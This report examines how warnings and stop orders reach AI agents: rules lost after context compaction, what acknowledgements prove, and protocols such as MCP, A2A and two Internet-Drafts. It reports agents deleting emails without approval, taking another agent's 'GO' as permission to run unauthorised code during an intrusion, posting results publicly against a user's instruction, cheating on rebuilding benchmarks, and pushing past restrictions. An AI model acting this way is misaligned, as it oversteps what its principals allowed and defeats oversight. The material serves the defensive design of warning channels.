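In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment based on Yue's case. They gave an agent a simulated inbox and told it to suggest deletions but wait for approval before acting. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an openly available model. Once the context passed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), the software compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message such as "continue". The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without approval afterwards.

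| | Emails deleted | No emails deleted |
|---|---|---|
| The summary kept the instruction | 2 sessions | 23 sessions |
| The summary dropped the instruction | 28 sessions | 47 sessions |

The agent deleted emails in 37% of the sessions in which the summary had dropped the instruction, and in 8% of the others. When the researchers repeated the instruction right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13, so an agent can still break a rule it has just read.

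*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on tasks with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule while it could see the full conversation, but after compaction summarized it, the models broke rules in 30% of trials. To check the cause, Chen edited the summaries given to one model. That model broke the rule in 60% of trials when the summary omitted the rule and in none when Chen restored it.

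The effect of compaction also depended on where the rule was placed. Compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, which holds standing instructions that many agent programs do not summarize. Violations rose by 50 percentage points when the rule was in an ordinary user message and by 33 when it was in a tool's output. This is a problem for warnings sent during a run, which OpenClaw, for example, adds as user messages.

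Chen deliberately used very short summaries, which exaggerates the problem for software that allows longer ones. With a limit of 300 words, 88% of the summaries kept the rule, compared with 23% at 15 words. Compaction raised violations by 50 points for company-specific rules but by only 6 for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing private data. Most warnings resemble the company rules, since a model couldn't have learned from its training that a particular disk is failing.

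Stronger models on long, realistic tasks also lose rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 on rebuilding existing programs under three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, although the software prompted the model to keep constraints that should persist. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex were missing an average of 2.73 rules, compared with 0.51 for Opus 4.6.

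The first summary kept about 69% of the rules. If every later summary had kept the same share of what was left, only about 3% would have survived ten summaries, but 36% did. Rules that get into the first few summaries may tend to stay in later ones. The average also mixes models that keep most rules with models that keep hardly any, which would produce the same pattern.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions between people and agents. The next summary left out 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 36.8% of the instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often work out what it was building by rereading its own files, but a ban on touching something may exist only in the conversation. For two of the three models, the timing of compaction made little difference to task scores, so a developer who watches only the scores could easily miss the loss.

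Overall, the summaries in these coding sessions kept 81% of instructions, while the average in Wang's main tests was only 17%. Wang's team inserted a single instruction into a conversation of about 100,000 tokens, often stitched together from unrelated conversations, and mostly used smaller models to write the summaries. The 81% figure is probably a better guide to ordinary coding sessions, but a warning unrelated to the agent's task more closely resembles the inserted instructions.

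Forgetting the rules does not explain every violation. In the program-rebuilding tests, agents that cheated started doing so before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context.

An agent can also forget instructions when nothing has been summarized. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model that the company designed to work on its own for very long periods. OpenAI found its models "worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts", meaning long runs. It reports that training improved this but doesn't say by how much.

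The most effective remedy so far is to store warnings separately and add them back after every compaction. Wang and colleagues kept more than 90% of instructions this way. When they instead asked the summariser to look out for such instructions, it kept fewer than 40% in the hardest setting. Chen's version added about 47 tokens and eliminated violations in the main tests. A stored warning also needs an expiry time or a way to cancel it. Otherwise, the agent will keep avoiding the server after somebody has replaced the disk.

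### What an agent's acknowledgement proves

A sender can look for four signs that a warning has worked.

| Sign | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The software returns an identifier for the message | The software has the message | Whether the model has read it |
| The agent restates the restriction | The model had the warning in its context when it answered | Whether its next action will comply |
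| The agent's later actions comply | The agent has not broken the restriction so far | Whether it still has the warning |
| Software outside the model withdraws the permission | The agent cannot use that permission for new actions | Whether earlier actions are still running |

A returned identifier is a machine acknowledgement. Relay distinguishes two kinds of receipt. "Accepted" means the receiving software has queued the message, and "delivered" means it has given the message to the agent. If the software delivers messages after each tool call, the technician would get "accepted" at 12:01 and "delivered" at 12:20. Someone who mistook "accepted" for "delivered" would believe for those 19 minutes that the agent had the message about the disk.

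An agent's reply of "understood" is weak evidence that it has understood a warning or will follow it. The word is a likely reply to almost any instruction and repeats nothing from the warning, so, like a pilot's WILCO, it cannot reveal a misreading. The model also chooses its next action separately, and a later summary may omit both the warning and the reply. According to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*, Yue's agent acknowledged afterwards that it had broken her instruction and apologised, so it could evidently still describe the rule after deleting the emails.

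The sender learns more by asking a question that the agent can answer only from the warning, such as "Which server must you not write to, and until when?" Answering may also help the agent keep the warning when its context is compacted. When Wang and colleagues tested a crude form of compaction that keeps only the last five turns, it preserved at most 0.4% of inserted instructions but 17.5% of those in real coding tasks, where agents sometimes repeated the instruction as they worked.

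An agent's later actions are better evidence that it has a warning than anything it says, but they can mislead too. In the inbox experiment, 70 sessions ended without a deletion after compaction, and in 47 of them the summary had left out the instruction, so the agent only appeared to be obeying it. Compliance is strongest as evidence when the agent had a clear reason to do the forbidden thing.

Withdrawing permission does not depend on the model. If an administrator cancels the agent's access to the new server at 12:01, the agent cannot use that access for another batch, even if it never reads the warning. Sending the warning does not withdraw permission, because a steering message in OpenClaw leaves the run's tool permissions unchanged. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that stop and approval functions in common agent software do not always halt actions already under way. The technician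 should therefore check the server to see whether files are still arriving.

The agent still needs to know why it has lost access. OpenAI reports that earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, but the long-running model often kept trying. An agent that reads "the disk is failing, so wait" has less reason to look for another way to finish the job. OpenAI has also added a monitor outside the model that reviews the whole session. It can pause the session even if the agent doesn't understand or agree, and it alerts the user, who decides whether the work should continue.

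### Whose warnings an agent should believe

A model receives web pages, tool results and notes from other agents as text, just as it receives the user's instructions. During the July intrusion at Hugging Face, according to extracts that OpenAI published, an agent recognised that running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorised, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on their shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as permission, reasoning "GO authorization arrived!", and went ahead, although the second agent had no authority to give permission.

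On the same board, some agents waited for a "GO" from the agent that had asked them to hold, but another agent complained that its peers had ignored requests to pause.

OpenAI is building training tasks that teach its models to distrust unauthorised instructions. This should help against a false "GO", but it could also make models ignore real warnings. Real emergency messages and good forgeries are both urgent and unexpected, and both tell the agent to abandon its task. If the model can judge a message only by its wording, training it to reject more forgeries will probably make it reject more real warnings too.

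The agent needs to know who sent a message and whether that sender has the authority to give the instruction, since a genuine source can lack it. In one of the July examples, OpenAI's long-running model had instructions from its user to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal chat. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results to GitHub, a public code-sharing site, and the model did so. The benchmark's instructions were genuine, but they could not override the user's. OpenAI soon closed the post, but several other participants had already seen the method and used it.

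How much proof an agent should require depends on what the message asks it to do. If a needless pause costs £20 and ignoring a true warning costs £20,000, the formula in the section on acknowledged warnings implies that the agent should pause when the chance that the warning is true exceeds about 0.1%. It can therefore reasonably pause for almost anyone, as long as a person checks soon afterwards and repeated false alarms cannot keep it idle. The agent should require a verified message before it resumes or takes any drastic action. For example, "the server is compromised, delete the backups" looks like a warning, but acting on it would do great damage if it were false.

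Anthropic's *Cross-session messaging* describes how Claude Code handles messages between a user's own sessions. The software tells the receiving agent that the message came from another session and never treats it as the user's consent, so a "GO" from another agent could not answer a permission prompt.

The same controls can block a true warning. By default, if a session skips permission prompts, Claude Code holds incoming messages for the user's approval unless the sending session skips prompts too. In an unattended session nobody can approve them, and the software drops a held message after five minutes, though it reports this to the sender if it can. An agent that works unattended with few checks may never see a warning from a more closely supervised one. The user can set such a session in advance to accept all messages, but that also lets in false warnings. It would be safer to keep a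 short list of senders who may pause the agent and have the software check it before the model reads a message. A verified warning could then skip the wait for approval, and the model would not have to infer from the wording whether it was real.

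## Proposed channels for warning AI agents

A list of senders who may pause an agent is useful only if those senders can reach the agent. Within one company, the software that runs the agents can deliver the senders' messages. But an outsider may discover a hazard first, as Hugging Face did in July when another company's agents broke into its systems. Two widely used protocols already carry messages across company boundaries, both between agents and tools and from one agent to another, but neither has a message type for safety warnings.

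### What the Model Context Protocol carries

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects AI applications to outside tools and data. The software around an agent's model acts as the client and sends requests to servers, for example to search a database. The announcement of the current version (Model Context Protocol, 2026) reports almost half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits, so a warning channel in MCP could reach many agents.

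That version, released on 28 July 2026, makes it harder for a server to contact a client uninvited. Servers could previously send requests to clients over a connection that stayed open. Now clients send the requests and servers respond, which lets any copy of a server handle any request. When a server needs something from the user, such as permission to delete data, it replies "input required", and the client repeats its request with the answer attached. This reply is the most direct way for a server to show a person a warning, but the server has to wait for the client's next request, and the client has to support such questions.

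Servers can also send notifications, which the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines as one-way messages that the receiver must not answer. Clients therefore do not acknowledge the notifications they receive. To be notified of changes on a server, a client opens a subscription listing the types of notification it wants, and the server acknowledges the subscription. The Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026) offers four types, covering changes to the server's tools, its prompts, its list of resources and the contents of particular resources, such as a file. None is a safety warning, and the server must not send a type that the client did not request.

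A company could work around this by publishing its warnings as a resource. Suppose a client subscribes to a file called "security notices". At 09:00 the server adds a warning and sends a notification, which contains the file's address but not the new text. The client then reads the file and passes the warning to the agent. The July version removed the redelivery of missed messages, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), so a client that loses its connection at 08:59 and reconnects at 09:05 never receives the notification. The client should therefore read the file whenever it reconnects. The server also sets how long clients may reuse a stored copy. If the limit is an hour, a client that missed the notification could rely on old notices for up to an hour, so a file of warnings needs a limit of a minute or less.

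The July version also removed "ping", a message for checking that the other side is still responding. A server that shuts down normally should send a final response, so a client can treat a connection that closes without one as a fault. But if a server freezes while the connection stays open, the client gets no such sign. The sender may also get no sign of a problem. For example, in Model Context Protocol's Python development kit, publishing a notification that nobody has subscribed to has no effect.

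The Model Context Protocol's *Logging* lists eight severity levels for log messages, including "alert", which means that somebody must act immediately. However, a server can send log messages only while it is handling a request in which the client asked for them, and the client does not have to show them to anyone. New software should not adopt the feature, which may be removed from the protocol after July 2027.

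### Cancelling work in progress

Under the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2025), either side could cancel a request it had sent. Now only clients send requests, so only they can cancel them. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), the server is to stop work and send no response. It may ignore the cancellation if it does not recognise the request, has already finished or cannot stop. The client receives nothing either way, so it cannot tell whether the work stopped.

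The client should also ignore a response that arrives after it cancels, even though that response could be the only sign that the server had already deleted the files. A client that cancels for safety reasons should at least log late responses and check the files. Applications should show the user that somebody requested a cancellation, but the rules do not require them to show whether it worked.

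When two programs run on the same computer, the client must send a cancellation message to cancel a request. Over the web, the client cancels by closing the connection, and the server must treat any disconnection as a cancellation. A network fault therefore stops the work, which is a safe default for most tasks. If the work is still needed, the client must send the request again with a new identifier. The server can recognise the repeat only if the client also includes its own reference number.

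The Model Context Protocol's official *Tasks* extension lets a client check the progress of a long task. The server must acknowledge a request to cancel the task, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The client may delete its records of the task as soon as it has sent the request, but for a safety stop it should keep checking until the task reaches a final state.

### Messages between agents

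The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent, the client, hand a task to another. During a long task, the other agent can push updates to a web address that the client has provided, according to the specification. This feature is optional, and a sample configuration from the Agentic AI Foundation switches it off. The client's web server answers each update with a status code, which is at most a machine acknowledgement. If an update is lost, the client can ask for the task's current state.

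A client that cancels an A2A task receives the task's state in reply, whereas MCP sends no reply to a cancellation. According to Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, if the agent supports cancellation, the client should then expect no further updates. In the version described in Vectara's *A2A Protocol*, the client receives an error if the task has already ended, so it can tell that the cancellation came too late. Whether a person is notified depends on the applications at each end.

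A reply of "cancelled" does not prove that the work has stopped. Suppose one company's agent uses A2A to ask another company's agent to transfer some data, and the second agent starts the transfer through an MCP tool. If the first agent cancels, the second can report the task as cancelled while the MCP server ignores the cancellation and keeps transferring the data. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) argues that tracking a task across both protocols is unreliable because they lack a common model of its state. The paper defines 30 properties for designers to check, such as that every user request eventually gets a response. Checking this property can reveal agents that wait for each other forever, but it sets no deadline. A warning could therefore satisfy a similar property even if it arrived after the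 hazard.

Both protocols also assume that the sender already has a connection to the agent. A software registry that discovers a malicious package usually has no connection to the agents that installed it. It could send an A2A message to an agent with a public address, but a coding agent on a laptop typically doesn't have one. An agent that did receive the message would have no particular reason to trust it.

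### Two Internet-Drafts

Two Internet-Drafts from 2026 deal with safety messages for AI. Internet-Drafts are working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one, and it expires after six months unless the author replaces it. Both drafts are first versions from individual authors, so neither is a standard.

*The ai-safety.txt Domain AI Safety Declaration* (Fane, 2026) proposes a small text file that an agent reads before it uses a website. The website's owner can declare that the content is safe for agents, that it resists attempts to plant instructions in it, and that agents and people see the same pages. The other fields are a security contact, a link to independent evidence and the date of the last check. The draft expires on 7 January 2027.

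The file describes a site's usual condition and was not designed to report emergencies. Changing the safety field to "false" means only that the owner no longer claims the site is safe. An agent that has already read the file may not read it again, and an attacker who takes over the site can leave the field at "true". Fane accepts that owners can make false claims and tells agents never to lower their defences because of one. The contact field may be the most useful part in an emergency, because it gives an agent's operator somebody to contact.

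*Context Relay Protocol (CRP)* (Vidiniotis, 2026) proposes rules for a gateway, a program that checks an AI model's answers before passing them on. Vidiniotis's company, AutoCyber AI, develops the protocol, and this draft version expires on 26 November 2026. An application sends its rules with its request. For example, the gateway could withhold answers with a critical risk of fabricated content and attach a warning to those with a high risk. The gateway can also report each violation to an address the application chooses.

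This is closer to a stop signal, but the hazard it covers is a bad answer. It would not warn an agent that a package it installed yesterday is malicious, and withholding an answer does not undo an action a tool has already carried out. The gateway signals a stop with HTTP status code 451, which normally means content is unavailable for legal reasons, so software not built for CRP could misread it.

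### Finding the operator

An outsider who knew who was responsible for an agent could also warn those people. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier linked to information about it, partly because it may not be clear whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system.

Hugging Face had this problem during the July break-in. An identifier with an emergency contact could have saved days if the agents' traffic had carried it. An agent that has escaped its sandbox may well send traffic without one. Websites could refuse unidentified agents, but this would work only if most legitimate agents had identifiers.

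The Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not currently provide a reliable identifier. Clients should name themselves in each request, but nobody verifies these names, and the MCP specification advises against using them for security decisions. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for AI agents, but this is an early project proposal and does not set a standard.

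### What a warning would need to contain

Suppose a software registry finds that version 3.4.1 of a package called "quickdate" steals passwords. It sends a warning at 09:00 UTC on 12 November. Twenty minutes later, it discovers that version 3.4.2 is also malicious and sends the following replacement warning. The package and all the values are invented.

| Field | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Identifier | QD-2026-002 |
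| Issuer | The software registry |
| Signature | A code made with the registry's private key, which software checks against a public key it already holds |
| Severity | Critical |
| Scope | Computers with quickdate 3.4.1 or 3.4.2 installed |
| Required action | Do not install or run these versions, pause agents on affected computers and alert the operator |
| Deadline | 09:25 UTC, five minutes after sending |
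| Expiry | The pause order lapses after 24 hours, and the ban on these versions lasts until the registry cancels it |
| Acknowledgement | Receipt to the registry within 30 seconds, and a list of paused agents to the operator |
| Replaces | QD-2026-001, which named only version 3.4.1 |

The Common Alerting Protocol has similar fields for most of these, though it was designed mainly for hazards in a geographic area. A warning to AI agents needs a scope precise enough for software to check automatically, so that agents without the package can keep working. The last field lets software ignore QD-2026-001 if it arrives late, instead of removing the ban on version 3.4.2.

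The pause and the ban expire differently because a pause becomes more expensive the longer it lasts, while the two versions will never become safe. When the pause order lapses, the software should check the registry for the latest information and let the operator restart the agents.

The list of paused agents goes only to the operator because it shows which computers are affected, and an attacker could use it to choose targets. Vidiniotis raises a similar concern about violation reports and recommends sending them only to an address belonging to the organisation that uses the gateway. The registry can check part of the effect itself by counting how many computers still request the malicious versions.

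The next table compares these fields with what the existing protocols and drafts provide.

| Field | MCP cancellation | A2A cancellation | ai-safety.txt | CRP violation report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Of the request | Of the task | None | Of the session |
| Issuer | The client | The client | The website's owner | The gateway |
| Signature | None in the message | Google's version requires a login | None, but a link to outside evidence | None |
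| Severity | None | None | None | Risk level |
| Scope | One request | One task | One website | One answer |
| Required action | Stop | Stop | None | None, as the gateway has already acted |
| Deadline | None | None | None | None |
| Expiry | None | None | None, only the date of the last check | None |
| Acknowledgement | Forbidden, except for a receipt in the Tasks extension | The task's state | None | None specified |
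| Replaces | None | None | A new file replaces the old one | None |

Adding the missing fields to any of the proposed channels would be easy, but it would be much harder to get many companies to agree on who may issue warnings and what their agents must do in response.

### A stop channel as a target

An attacker who can forge a warning could stop a competitor's agents, or switch off a defensive agent just before an attack. Vidiniotis offers three protections against tampering with a gateway's rules. Each set of rules is tied to a code for one session, the gateway rejects malformed rules, and an agent that takes orders from another agent may tighten the rules it inherits but not loosen them.

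The third protection stops an attacker from weakening the rules but not from using them to cause a shutdown. One permitted rule marks every source of information as untrusted and so blocks every answer. An attacker who managed to insert it would be making the rules stricter, which the draft allows. A warning channel has the same weakness, because every false order to stop looks like extra caution.

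Requiring more than one signature would help. Suppose there is a 1% chance that an attacker has stolen an issuer's key, and a 1% chance that the issuer is unavailable when a real warning is needed. If each issuer's problems are independent of the others', the risks are as follows.

| Signatures required | An attacker can forge a warning | A real warning cannot go out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 from a single issuer | 1% | 1% |
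| 2 from two issuers | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 2 from three issuers | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1 from three issuers | 2.97% | 0.0001% |

Requiring signatures from two of three issuers reduces both risks by a factor of more than 30. The benefit largely disappears if all three issuers store their keys with the same company. The second issuer also needs time to check the evidence, which could take longer than the five minutes in the quickdate example. A registry could send a single-signature warning that only bans new installations, then add the pause once a second issuer has signed.

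### False warnings that stop many agents

Genuine issuers also make mistakes. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A warning channel that many operators trust could spread a mistake just as widely.

If a needless pause costs £20 per agent, a false warning that stops 100,000 agents costs £2 million. If the software first checks the warning's scope and only 2% of the agents have the affected package, the cost falls to £40,000. Either cost could be higher, because agents that stop together may interrupt services that depend on one another.

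Restarting agents after a false warning can take longer than the mistake lasted. If ten people each need three minutes to review a paused agent, 2,000 agents will take them ten hours. For a false package warning, one decision should release every agent that stopped for the same reason. Vidiniotis proposes a mode in which the gateway reports what it would have blocked without blocking anything. A similar mode for warnings would let a company see in advance how many of its agents a given message would stop.

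### When the operator disagrees

An outsider's warning may also conflict with what the operator wants. A hospital might prefer to keep its scheduling agent running on an affected computer until a replacement is ready, because pausing it would leave staff without a rota. The people running the registry would be warning about the package without knowing the hospital's circumstances.

According to *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026), MCP and A2A leave deployers to decide which evidence should restrict an agent's authority. The paper proposes settling this in advance with mandatory checks. If a check fails or its result is unknown, the agent may not take the action, however well it scores on everything else. If a required human review doesn't happen in time, the agent waits or stops. A verified package warning could make one of these checks fail.

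The alternative to mandatory checks is to combine all the evidence into one risk score, which can dilute a serious warning. Zabolotnii cites a software company's example in which a message with an 85% chance of being a request for passwords adds only 0.38 to the score, below the blocking threshold of 0.6. In a test on 174 constructed cases, a score with weights and a threshold from a published example let through 56 of the 63 actions it should have blocked. After tuning with hindsight, though, the score made the same decisions as the mandatory checks in every case.

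In a test of 124 new cases, the mandatory checks let through 35 of the 79 actions they should have blocked, because no detector covered those hazards. Another company's AI model wrote the cases without knowledge of the design. The cases were artificial and about coding agents, so the results are weak evidence of how the checks would perform in real use. But they suggest why an operator might want warnings from outsiders, who may detect hazards that its own checks cannot.

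The operator can keep control by deciding beforehand which issuers may pause its agents, and for which hazards. For an agent that cannot safely pause, the operator can specify another response, such as blocking new installations and calling a named person. The hospital's scheduling agent could then keep running while staff prepare the replacement, though the hospital would bear the risk of leaving the agent on, rather than the registry.
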